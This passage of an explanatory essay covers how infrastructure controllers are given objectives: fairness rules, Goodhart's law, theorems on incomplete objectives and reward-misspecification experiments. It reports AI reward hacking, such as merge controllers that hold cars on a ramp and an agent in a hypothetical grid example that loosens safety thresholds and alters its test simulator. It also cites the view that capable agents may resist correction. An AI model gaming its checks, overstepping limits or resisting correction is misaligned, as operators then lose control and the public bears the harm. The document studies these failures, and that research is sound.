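Between these two lies a family of rules called alpha-fairness, which engineers use to share capacity on communication networks. The designer chooses a number α, zero or higher, and maximises

the sum over everyone of u^(1 − α) / (1 − α),

or the sum of log u when α is exactly 1. Under this formula, a small gain to someone who already has u counts in proportion to 1/u^α. If α is 0, all gains count equally and the rule is a plain sum. If α is 1, a gain to someone with half as much counts twice, and if α is 2 it counts four times. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches max-min.

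An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. A grid faces 20 emergencies, and in each one the controller must cut 20 MWh from either district A or district B. The operator values electricity at $5,000 per MWh in A and $20,000 in B, so each cut costs $100,000 in A or $400,000 in B. A controller that minimises total cost cuts A all 20 times, for $2 million. Alternating between the districts would cost $5 million.

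To apply the other rules, let u be the value of the electricity each district keeps over the 20 emergencies, and assume each district needs exactly 20 MWh every time. If the controller cuts A n times, A keeps $100,000 × (20 − n) and B keeps $400,000 × n. For α above 0, the best n satisfies n/(20 − n) = 4^(1/α − 1), which gives these results, rounded to whole cuts:

| Rule | Cuts to A | Cuts to B | Total cost (million dollars) |
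|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 20 | 0 | 2.0 |
| α = 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 3.2 |
| α = 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| α = 2 | 7 | 13 | 5.9 |
| Max-min | 4 | 16 | 6.8 |

In the last row, max-min blacks out the district that values power most because A's electricity has a lower dollar value, so A needs four times as much of it to end up with the same $1.6 million as B. If the designer instead minimises the larger of the two districts' losses, the result reverses, with 16 cuts for A and 4 for B. If the designer counts megawatt-hours instead of dollars, each district has 10. All three designers could truthfully claim to be protecting the worst-off district, because they define "worst-off" differently and the rule's name does not specify which definition to use.

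### When poverty looks like indifference

District B might have the higher value because it contains a hospital, or because its residents would pay more to avoid a blackout. But people can only offer money they have. A family that has trouble paying its rent may offer very little to keep the heating on, even if the cold would make a child ill. If the operator enters that offer as the value of the family's electricity, the controller cannot distinguish the family from one that does not mind losing power.

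Economists can correct for this with distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. The UK government calculates the weight for a group as

(national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3,

after adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of households. This is the idea behind alpha-fairness applied to income, with α equal to 1.3.

Suppose the median income is $30,000 in A, $90,000 in B and $60,000 nationally. A's weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.46, and its $5,000 becomes about $12,300. B's weight is about 0.59, and its $20,000 becomes about $11,800. Cutting B now gives the lower weighted sum, so the controller cuts B all 20 times. The weights move the whole burden from one district to the other without sharing it out. Any controller that minimises a plain or weighted sum will keep cutting the same district if the values stay the same from one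 emergency to the next, because even a slight difference between the districts decides every cut the same way.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

A standard justification in economics for adding up dollars is the Kaldor–Hicks test, which the British economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay them.

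Switching from alternating power cuts to always cutting off A's power easily passes the test. B's losses fall from $4 million to nothing, while A's rise from $1 million to $2 million. B could give A $2 million, and both would be better off. The policy passes even if B pays A nothing and A bears all 20 cuts.

The older and stricter Pareto test approves a change only if it makes nobody worse off. To meet it here, B would really have to pay. If A also had the right to turn the deal down, its residents could ask for more money or refuse at any price. Under Kaldor–Hicks, the analyst works out what payment would be enough and stops there. Nobody needs an answer from A, so consent drops out of the calculation at this step. (Whether a payment people cannot refuse would amount to consent is a separate matter.)

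The calculation also treats the $5,000 as a price at which A would sell. But people may demand far more to give up their electricity than they would pay to keep it. Someone on a home ventilator might have only $50 to spend on electricity and still refuse any sum to go without it. An analyst who uses willingness to pay records the $50 but not the refusal.

### Objections to adding people up

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person can sensibly accept a painful dental visit now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person gets the benefit. A sum over a population extends this reasoning to people who do not share each other's gains. The residents of A get nothing from the lights staying on in B, so the city's overall gain does not give them a reason to accept their loss.

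Adding up benefits and harms also lets many small benefits outweigh one severe harm. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Thomas Scanlon imagines a technician at a television station who is getting very painful electric shocks from equipment that has fallen on him. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do it at once, however many people are watching. A controller that adds up viewers' enjoyment would leave him there if the audience were large enough. Giving every minute saved the same value has the same effect on the roads, where enough one-minute savings will outweigh a death.

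Defenders of aggregation reply that refusing to aggregate has consequences that are just as hard to accept. If an operator must cut off either ten homes or 10,000 similar ones, nearly everyone thinks the numbers matter. Max-min gives weight only to the worst-off, so it would impose heavy losses on thousands of people to make the worst-off person slightly better off. A more moderate position is to add up harms of similar seriousness but never let trivial ones outweigh grave ones. The designer then has to decide how serious a harm must be to count against a grave one.

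The economist John Harsanyi defended the sum rule differently. Suppose people had to choose a rule before knowing where they would live, with an equal chance of A or B. The average loss per district is $1 million under the sum rule and $2.5 million with alternating cuts, so someone who cares only about the average would choose the sum rule. The argument is stronger when people actually face that uncertainty. If storms changed which district was cheaper to cut, everyone would sometimes win and sometimes lose. But in the example the values never change, so the residents of A already know they will lose every time.

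Many economists would rather keep the unweighted sum and help the losers through taxes and benefits. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) argues that analysts should report the total gain and who receives it separately, and leave the weighing to decision-makers and politics. He says that distributional weights blend efficiency and fairness into one figure, and that evidence does not establish how much more a dollar is worth to one person than to another. Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function*, also objects that weights shift policy analysis towards redistribution. But an unweighted sum also involves a judgement, because it gives everyone's dollar the same weight. Cordes notes that standard analysis makes this assumption implicitly.

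His solution works for a written report, where a minister can read two tables and weigh them. The UK government likewise tells officials not to rely on a single summary figure and to consider effects they cannot express in money. An automatic controller, such as a dispatch program that runs every five minutes, needs its objective in advance. Its decisions involve no such judgement unless a person reviews them or an engineer has already turned the judgement into weights or limits.

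### Where distributional weights stand now

The UK government permits weights but requires officials to show the unweighted result beside the weighted one. In the United States, the White House budget office encouraged weights in its 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the federal guide to analysing regulations. The revision applied to newly proposed rules from 1 March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, but the Trump administration withdrew it less than a year later, in early 2025, and restored the 2003 version.

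Distributional weighting still has supporters. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that, with weights, a dollar of impact would represent the same welfare at every income. Its author had worked on a 2024 analysis at the Food and Drug Administration, the first with distributional weights to appear in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

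*Distribution Incidence Research* (Batley, 2026), a study for Britain's Department for Transport, found that governments rarely use weights in official work and that none use them in transport. The study supports the case for weights, but few British traffic models separate travellers by income, and the available income data is too coarse for most of the others. It is also hard to tell who ends up benefiting. A faster road can raise rents nearby, so an analyst may give extra weight to a poor commuter's saved time when the commuter's landlord will get much of the value through higher rent. An engineer who wanted to add weights to a traffic controller would face the same gaps in the data.

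### Objectives that can be outbid and limits that cannot

A designer can protect people from the effects of a summed objective either by weighting the sum or by adding a constraint. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) treats this choice as part of misspecified values, the first of six problems that users of optimisation tend to neglect. Values are misspecified when a designer leaves out something that matters or puts it in the wrong place. The paper covers optimisation in general, including conventional software and machine learning.

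A constraint rules out some choices but gives the controller no reason to do better than the limit requires. In the two-district example, if the city adds a rule that no district may lose power more than 12 times, the controller cuts A 12 times and B eight times, at a cost of $4.4 million. It cuts A as often as the rule allows because each cut moved from A to B adds $300,000. Laufer and colleagues describe the same behaviour in housing, where a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats has a financial reason to build only the minimum.

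The city could instead put fairness in the objective by charging the controller a penalty for each cut one district suffers beyond the number in the other. With a penalty of $100,000, the controller still cuts A all 20 times, because moving a cut to B closes the gap by two and saves $200,000 in penalties, which is less than the extra cost of cutting B. Once the penalty passes $150,000, the controller alternates between the districts. A is protected only if the penalty is large enough compared with the money at stake, and a rise in B's value per MWh could end that protection without anyone deciding to treat A worse.

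Swapping the objective and the constraint can change a whole service. Laufer and colleagues compare private bus companies, which maximise profit under a contract requiring some service in poor neighbourhoods, with a public agency, which maximises access within a budget. Both arrangements include access and cost, yet they can leave the same neighbourhood with very different service. Some values also make poor objectives on their own, since a carmaker that maximised safety above everything else would make cars that never moved.

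A constraint is the natural choice for a protection that no amount of benefit to others should override, but it can leave the controller with no permitted action. If the city limited each district to nine cuts, this would happen after 18 emergencies. An engineer would then have to raise the limit or let the program exceed it at a penalty, which would turn the protection back into a term that other gains can outweigh.

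The second problem is how to divide choices into separate decisions. A transport authority that sets its carpool lanes first and its tolls afterwards will miss the effect each has on the other. Similar problems arise when decisions are repeated. Predictive policing software sent officers to places with many recorded crimes, where they could record more, and those new records then drew more officers. A power controller that solves each emergency separately has no record of the 19 times it has already cut power to A, so it cannot even out the burden.

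Laufer and colleagues also warn that an objective may serve only the people who wrote it. A company board with no union members may put dividends ahead of wages, and a factory's objective may leave out the people who live downstream. The fourth problem is bad measurement. An algorithm that American health services used to allocate extra care predicted patients' future costs instead of their needs. Black patients had had less access to care, which lowered their costs, so the algorithm recommended too few of them for help. Basing the value of lost load on what people can pay could likewise understate the needs of those who can pay less.

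A fifth problem is that engineers often simplify the optimisation so they can compute an answer in time. If they then call the answer optimal without reporting how far it could be from the true optimum, users will trust it too much.

The last problem is using the word "optimal" as a moral justification. Laufer and colleagues point out that a designer can make almost any decision optimal by picking the right objective and limits, and that swapping "minimise" for "maximise" makes the worst choice the optimal one. In the two-district example, cutting power to A 20, ten or four times can each be optimal, depending on the rule. A resident of A who hears only that the blackout schedule was optimal cannot tell which rule the operator used, or whether anyone considered another.

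## Why optimising an incomplete objective can do harm

Every objective leaves something out. A traffic controller may count the delay to vehicles but not how long pedestrians wait to cross. The omission may do no harm at first, since better signal timing can help both groups. But if the controller runs out of improvements that help everyone, it may raise its score further by worsening things the score ignores, such as pedestrians' waiting time. An objective is misspecified if the policy that scores best on it is not the best by the standard its designers intended. Mathematical work gives conditions under which misspecified objectives lead to disaster, and others under which the damage stays small.

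### Four ways a proxy fails

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can occur without AI, but they matter more as the optimiser gets stronger.

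Regressional failure comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose a city tries out 100 signal plans for a day each. The plans' true savings vary with a standard deviation of one second per driver, and chance differences in each day's traffic add an error of the same size. The winning plan will typically look about 3.5 seconds better than the average plan but really be only about 1.8 seconds better, which still makes it a good choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, treats this as the easiest kind of failure to overcome, because an analyst who knows how large the errors usually are can reduce the winning score to account for them.

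Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which the proxy worked. A water utility can reduce leakage by lowering the pressure in its pipes, and over the usual range this saves water without causing harm. But if the pressure falls too far, dirty groundwater can seep in through the same leaks. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can handle, so its readings are least reliable in the most damaging winds. *Embedded Agency* points out that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp and data from normal operation give little sign of it.

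In the causal kind, an action changes the relationship it was based on. A planner may have an accurate map of wind speeds, but a large group of turbines slows the wind around it and makes the map inaccurate. A controller can also change the measure without affecting the goal. If traffic signals hold cars on a side street before they reach the first sensor, recorded delay falls while the drivers wait just as long.

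Adversarial failure involves other people with their own aims. A utility that pays factories to use less power than normal on hot days gives them a reason to raise their "normal" use beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. An AI system could also manipulate its own proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how language models are trained, describes its models as too weak to do this but says it is plausible that later ones would succeed.

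### What happens to the things an objective ignores

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, set out a model of an objective that is accurate about some things and silent about others. It has four parts:

1. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, such as traffic flow, pedestrian access and air quality. People's true value, U, rises with every one of them.
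2. The attributes share limited resources. A constraint function C, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero. Once the resources are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute k also has a lowest possible level, b_k.
3. The designer names only J of the attributes in the objective, where J is smaller than L.
4. The controller changes the world step by step until its score approaches the highest value possible, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

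If the world settles into a fixed state under these conditions, every unnamed attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the controller could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a named attribute, and score higher, so the world would not have settled yet.

The controller can do harm without being hostile. Its objective might omit people's ability to refuse. If the objective counts only efficiency, and customers who opt out make a programme less efficient, the controller scores higher by giving customers fewer ways to opt out.

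This result does not establish that the outcome is bad, because a minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which the outcome must be bad. Let u be any level of true value, however low. For any objective that rises with the named attributes, and any unnamed attribute k, there is a threshold B such that if k's minimum, b_k, is below B, full optimisation reduces the true value to u or lower. This holds whichever attributes the designer names and whatever route the controller takes.

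The theorem requires that, for every u, the set of achievable states worth at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds if the extra value each attribute brings for the resources it uses shrinks towards zero, provided that value and resource use are each sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that an extra unit of an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Where it fails, a controller can pursue some incomplete objective to the end while true value keeps returning to a decent level.

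The proof extends the earlier swap. Among achievable states worth at least u, there is by compactness a highest objective score, m. If b_k is low enough, the controller can start from a state with that score, reduce attribute k slightly, and use the freed resources to increase a named attribute, which raises the score above m. A controller that keeps raising its score will therefore eventually pass m. No achievable state worth at least u scores above m, so true value must have fallen below u by then.

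### Ten units of street

A hypothetical city has ten units of street space and signal time to divide between vehicle throughput, x, and pedestrian access, y. The true value is √x + √y, so both matter equally and each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The AI controller's objective, however, includes only x.

| Throughput x (counted) | Pedestrian access y (not counted) | True value |
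|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The street starts with too little room for vehicles, so at first the controller improves things for the city as a whole. A trial that moved from x = 2 to x = 4 would show a real benefit, even if its evaluators measured pedestrian access perfectly. They could reasonably conclude that the controller worked and still be wrong about what it would do next. Early gains show only that increasing the objective also increases the true value near the starting position, not that the objective is right.

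The decline also comes with little warning. The city is no worse off than at the start until x passes 8, and almost two-thirds of the fall from the peak comes in the last unit of x. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures such failures by the drop from the curve's highest point to its end, which here is 1.31 before the paper's rescaling. In traffic simulations, more capable controllers have also sometimes done worse on the true goal.

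In this example the value stops falling at 3.16, because pedestrians cannot have less than no access and the formula puts only a limited penalty on having none. With logarithms in place of square roots, the value starts at 2.77 and peaks at 3.22. It is −4.6 when pedestrians have a thousandth of a unit left, and it falls without limit as their share approaches zero. Choosing between the two formulas means judging how bad it is to have nothing. Square roots might suit a crossing that saves people a short detour, but logarithms better reflect how bad it is to have no drinking water.

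Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Four attributes matter: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. If the system's objective includes only two of these, users and owners together eventually end up worse off than they started, whichever two the designer chooses.

### When over-optimising does little damage

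According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Goodhart's law does not make every proxy harmful, and stronger optimisation does not always make things worse. The effect depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers only objectives that omit some attributes. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report that Neth criticised this limit in a review of the theorem, arguing that simplified objectives that respond to every attribute also deserve study. The street example supports the criticism. If the city's objective is √x + ½√y, which gives pedestrians half the weight they deserve, the controller stops at x = 8 and the city is exactly as well off as when it began. But if the objective is x + ½y, the controller goes to x = 10, because a unit of throughput always scores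 more than a unit of access. The objective therefore had to include pedestrians and also reflect that losing the last of their access is worse than losing the first.

Whether optimising a proxy does harm can also depend on how large its errors get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a score as the true goal plus an error, and mostly assume the goal and the error are unrelated. If both follow a bell curve, the true goal keeps improving as a decision-maker chooses from a smaller and smaller share of top-scoring options, although its link with the score slowly weakens. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are far more common than under a bell curve, the top scores can belong mostly to options with enormous errors. When that tail is heavier than the goal's, choosing still higher scores can make the true result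 worse.

The difference is large even for a proxy that looks excellent. With heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of options than

√(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. At a correlation of 0.99 this is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. With bell-curve errors, by contrast, their rough formula allows a correlation of 0.99 to guide a choice of the best option in about 50 billion. A dispatch program picks one set of outputs from an enormous number of possible ones, so it selects far more finely than the top 1%, and a great deal depends on which kind of error its objective has.

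Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error and the goal are unrelated. When both follow bell curves, they find that pursuing the score still improves the goal, provided the goal varies more than the error. They call this outcome benign because the score stops distinguishing between the best options but does no harm. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to go with poor results, and there optimising the score drives the goal to its minimum. A somewhat lighter tail in that case made the goal fall faster. Predicting harm therefore requires knowing how the errors relate to the goal, as well as how large they are.

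Most power grid blackouts are small, but very large ones happen far more often than a bell curve would predict, because one failure can overload other lines and set off a cascade. An objective that leaves out this risk could be nearly right on most days but badly wrong on the few days when a cascade is likely.

### Results for more capable AI

Cross and colleagues ask whether testing an AI's values before putting it to work can rule out a disaster. In their example, an AI controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. People value the result at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn, which makes them crash. A flawed AI could agree with people on the first three settings but value the crash at 1.0, and it would then choose the crash because it values that result most.

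A theorem shows that this generalises. If there are finitely many states, people do not value them all equally, and none is perfect, then a test that allows even one state to be valued wrongly can pass an objective that leads to the worst possible result as the AI's power grows. A junction with 20 switches has over a million settings, and the test would have to check that the objective values every one correctly. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce such an objective.

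Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation, such as a quantiliser, which picks at random from a top-scoring share of the options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. With 20 switches and a single wrongly valued setting, picking from the top 1% would choose the bad setting about once in 10,000 decisions instead of every time. No railway would accept even that rate. Railways already use interlocking equipment that blocks conflicting routes whatever the signaller or the software requests. The AI in the example controls the interlocking itself, so the equipment is not an independent check on it, which is a good reason to keep the interlocking out of its control.

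In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for a limit on optimising general-purpose AI. They point out that training never fully achieves the objective a developer writes, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite and the training process stops short of the best answer. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developer wants. The model's behaviour therefore differs from what was intended, and nobody can describe the difference well enough to predict when further optimisation will become harmful. They consider harm a plausible default outcome, and expect that sufficiently capable agents would also resist correction.

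Their account of imperfect training and imperfect objectives applies to any learned controller. Their claim about the default is weaker because it relies on heavy-tail theorems that researchers have proved only for particular distributions, and not knowing how errors are distributed is no evidence that the tail is heavy. Their remedy is to stop early, but if nobody can locate the breaking point, a developer cannot be sure of having stopped early enough. The fear of resistance to correction has little bearing on a program that can only choose between five speed limits. It matters more for the general-purpose agents that some utilities plan to use.

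Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a highly capable AI about human preferences to make it safe. They study objectives that score only outcomes, and assume that the designer fixes the objective before the AI learns about its environment. The AI then finds the policy that scores best. They also assume that how good an outcome is has no connection with whether the AI can achieve it, and that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that is no higher than what an ignorant, harmless policy would achieve. Under these assumptions,

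information needed ≥ D / p.

Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable AI could bring about any one outcome. D measures, in bits, how far the safety threshold lies above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. It grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the many backup outcomes the designer must describe because the AI will be unable to achieve most of them.

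The size of this requirement depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 from pursuing an arbitrary goal, and p of one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for an AI that writes software for a business, where describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a designer might need millions or billions of them. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real network. The theorem also makes the severe assumption that outcomes reveal nothing about one another, but an AI that learns that one blackout is bad should expect the next to be bad too. A second theorem lets outcomes within a group share the same value, though it still assumes that each group reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could be enormous even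 then.

Marklund and colleagues invent an example in which a utility has an AI agent maintain the software that runs its grid, and rewards it for reducing the number of outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts part of the grid down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. There are fewer outages, but the risk of a huge blackout grows. The utility could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every such trick in advance.

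They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer provides, optimising some objective to some limited degree will improve on the starting point, as long as some of the equally promising starting policies would in fact do better than others. The law does not specify how much to optimise.

### Which assumptions hold on a real network

Physical limits usually keep losses finite. A street can lose at most all of its pedestrian access, and a household all of its water. But the result that attributes left out of the objective fall to their minimum still applies, and if one of those attributes is a home's electricity supply, someone there who depends on a ventilator may die.

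The theorem also requires everything that matters to compete for the same resources, which is often not the case at first. Retiming a badly set traffic signal can shorten the wait for both drivers and pedestrians, and fixing a leak leaves more water for everyone. Competition begins once the easy improvements run out, so a controller may look harmless for longer on a poorly run network than on a well-run one.

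Most of the infrastructure controllers described so far can take only a restricted set of actions, so they don't meet the theorem's assumption that a controller can push its score as high as physically possible. The learned policy on I-24 cannot post a limit below 30 miles per hour, and the cooling AI had 59 limits on its actions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a controller values the attributes named in its objective correctly and leaves all others unchanged, any gain in its score is a real gain. In the street example, though, this would keep pedestrians at 8 units and rule out the improvement from 4.24 to 4.47. A looser rule reserving at least 2 units for pedestrians would allow that improvement and ensure that the city never ended up worse off than it started. Both rules depend on someone having thought of pedestrians, and neither would protect them from an agent that can rewrite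 its own limits, like the one in Marklund and colleagues' example.

Periodic correction by people helps under narrower conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the controller might destroy a great deal of something the objective leaves out for a tiny gain in its score, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. If the controller wastes nothing, people can guarantee steady improvement by always including in the objective the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use, and by changing the objective before the controller has moved too far. At x = 2, a little more street brings twice as much value when it goes to vehicles as when it goes to pedestrians, so the objective should count throughput. Past x = 5, it brings more value when it goes to pedestrians. A city that reviews the street after every unit can stop there, but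 if it waits until the controller has moved eight units, pedestrians will have no space left.

Infrastructure has only part of this safeguard. An operator can override a speed limit or a dispatch instruction, but the objective stays the same, so the controller will keep choosing similar settings. Changing the objective can be slow. MISO needed a federal regulator's approval to raise a single number, the value of lost load. Controllers also optimise at very different speeds. A dispatch program solves its whole problem in each cycle, so with the street's objective it would go straight to x = 10, without the early gains. A policy trained in simulation, like the one on I-24, is mostly optimised before any driver sees a sign. Engineers can look for harm at that stage, but only among the effects they built into the simulation.

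In the model, a single person also corrects the objective, sees the whole state of the world, and has the preferences that define its true value. A network serves many people who disagree, and the operator who can change the objective may not be among the people it harms. To know that it should stop at x = 5, the city would have to measure pedestrian access, which it may have left out of the objective because it was hard to measure.

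## Experiments in simulated traffic and epidemic control

The theorem on incomplete objectives describes a controller that optimises as far as its environment allows. Real training stops earlier, so experiments are needed to find out whether practical controllers do the same kind of harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the experiment from which later researchers took their test cases. They used reinforcement learning to train AI controllers on deliberately flawed rewards, known as proxies. They then scored the controllers' behaviour on a "true reward", which represented what the designers wanted and which the controllers never received during training. Reward hacking occurs when a controller scores well on the proxy through behaviour that does badly on the intended goal.

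### Nine flawed rewards

The team used four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the AI drives a few cars among simulated human drivers, where an on-ramp joins a highway or where a road narrows from four lanes to one. In the epidemic simulator, it sets how strict social distancing rules are during a COVID-19 outbreak, using data from Austin, Texas. In the third, the AI gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and earns points by destroying enemies.

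A proxy has the wrong weights if it counts the right things but gives some too little importance. It has the wrong concept if it measures something different from the goal, such as average speed instead of travel time. It has the wrong scope if it covers only part of the network. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | True reward as the AI model grows |
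|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No drop |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of travel time | Concept | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Scope | Sudden drop |
| Epidemic | Penalises illness too little | Weights | No drop |
| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Concept | Sudden drop |
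| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | Weights | No drop |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Concept | No drop |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concept | Gradual drop |

Pan and colleagues varied the controllers' ability by changing the size of their neural networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. Larger networks generally scored higher on the proxy, but with five of the nine proxies they scored lower on the true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward fell abruptly at a certain size because the controller switched to a different strategy. A company that extrapolated from tests of small controllers would not have predicted the drop.

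The team also made controllers more capable in other ways, testing each in one simulator. In the traffic simulator, they let the AI set a car's acceleration more precisely, and the true reward fell while the proxy hardly changed. In the epidemic simulator, they increased random testing to give the controller better information, and the true reward fell slightly. An agency could therefore buy better sensors for a controller with a flawed objective and get a worse result.

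In Riverraid, the true reward rose at first and then fell during longer training on the proxy that penalises jerky movement too little. This proxy is one of the four that did no harm as networks grew, so that finding applies only to network size and does not show that the proxy is safe.

The proxy that discouraged shooting did no harm because it also rewarded the plane for surviving. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, which also raised the true reward. Some controllers, though, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting or making progress. Three of the four proxies with the wrong weights did no harm as networks grew, but the fourth, which penalised lane changes too little, was harmful. An engineer therefore cannot tell whether a proxy will do harm from the kind of flaw alone.

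### Cars that never merge

In one merging experiment, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller neural networks learned to merge the AI cars onto the highway by slowing the other traffic a little. Larger ones held the AI cars on the ramp. Cars on the highway far outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for merging cars, so the average speed rose. The average commute became much longer because of the cars held on the ramp.

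A hypothetical example shows how a traffic controller scored on average speed can do better by blocking a highway ramp. Twenty cars each have five miles to travel, 18 of them on the highway and two on the ramp. If the two merge, everyone drives at 50 mph and arrives in six minutes. If the controller keeps the two stopped on the ramp, the other 18 drive at 60 mph, and the average speed of all 20 cars is 54 mph. The 18 drivers save a minute each, but if the other two wait an hour before driving on at 60 mph, the average commute rises from six minutes to 11.

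At these speeds, blocking the ramp raises the average speed only if fewer than one car in six is on it. If four of the 20 cars were waiting there, the average would be 48 mph, and the controller would score higher by letting them merge. The flaw in the proxy therefore hurts ramp drivers only while they are a small minority.

Rewarding short commutes would stop the controller from blocking the ramp for an hour, but it would not guarantee fair treatment, because the average commute is also a population-level variable. If the controller held the two cars for nine minutes and then let them drive at 60 mph, the average commute would still fall slightly, because the other 18 drivers would save more time in total than the two lost. Real ramp meters deliberately impose this kind of wait on drivers.

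### Restrictions before anyone sees a reason

The epidemic controller acts once per simulated day. It receives test results but not the true number of infections, and it can raise, lower or maintain restrictions, which have five levels. The true reward balances public health, the economy and political cost, but the flawed proxy omits political cost.

Larger networks trained on this proxy imposed restrictions much sooner than smaller ones, and did better on both of the outcomes the proxy measured. Acting early kept the number of patients in intensive care low. It also kept the average level of restrictions low, because the outbreak never grew large enough to need a long shutdown.

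Pan and colleagues count the policy as worse because it imposed strict rules while hospitals were still quiet, and people who see no emergency may resist. Political cost is this model's closest measure of public acceptance. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a version of the task in which the proxy reward gives infections a weight of 10, lower restrictions 0.1 and smooth changes 0.01. The true reward adds political cost, also with a weight of 10.

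Whether the early restrictions were a mistake depends on the weight given to political cost. Someone who set that weight close to zero would conclude that the larger network had learned to control an epidemic better. The merging result is less open to dispute, since hardly anyone thinks a road works well if some cars never leave the ramp.

Adding a penalty to the reward for the political trouble a policy is estimated to cause would not amount to asking for consent either. The restrictions would still change the simulated residents' behaviour directly, and no resident could refuse them. The penalty could also lead the controller to wait until hospitals were visibly filling up, when the same restrictions would look more justified. A government could publish its forecast and try to persuade people to accept early measures, but this controller can only change the stage of restrictions.

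### How far these results apply

Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so five failures out of nine does not estimate how often real projects go wrong. The simulators are also much simpler than a city. The simulated human drivers follow a fixed formula, going as fast as they can and slowing when they get close to the car ahead, and they cannot complain to the highway agency. On a real road, somebody would probably report a blocked ramp within minutes, but a controller that made ramp traffic wait slightly too long every day would be harder to catch.

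The experiment by Pan and colleagues is evidence that plausible proxies can fail too. They measured how closely each proxy followed the true reward across 30 simulated runs. Most of the correlations were strongly positive, including in cases where the controller went on to hack the reward. The only negative correlation was for average speed at the merge.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that higher average speeds went with shorter commutes when the AI-controlled cars drove like humans, which makes average speed look like a sensible proxy. The relationship broke down once a controller optimised speed, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

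### Detecting a harmful policy

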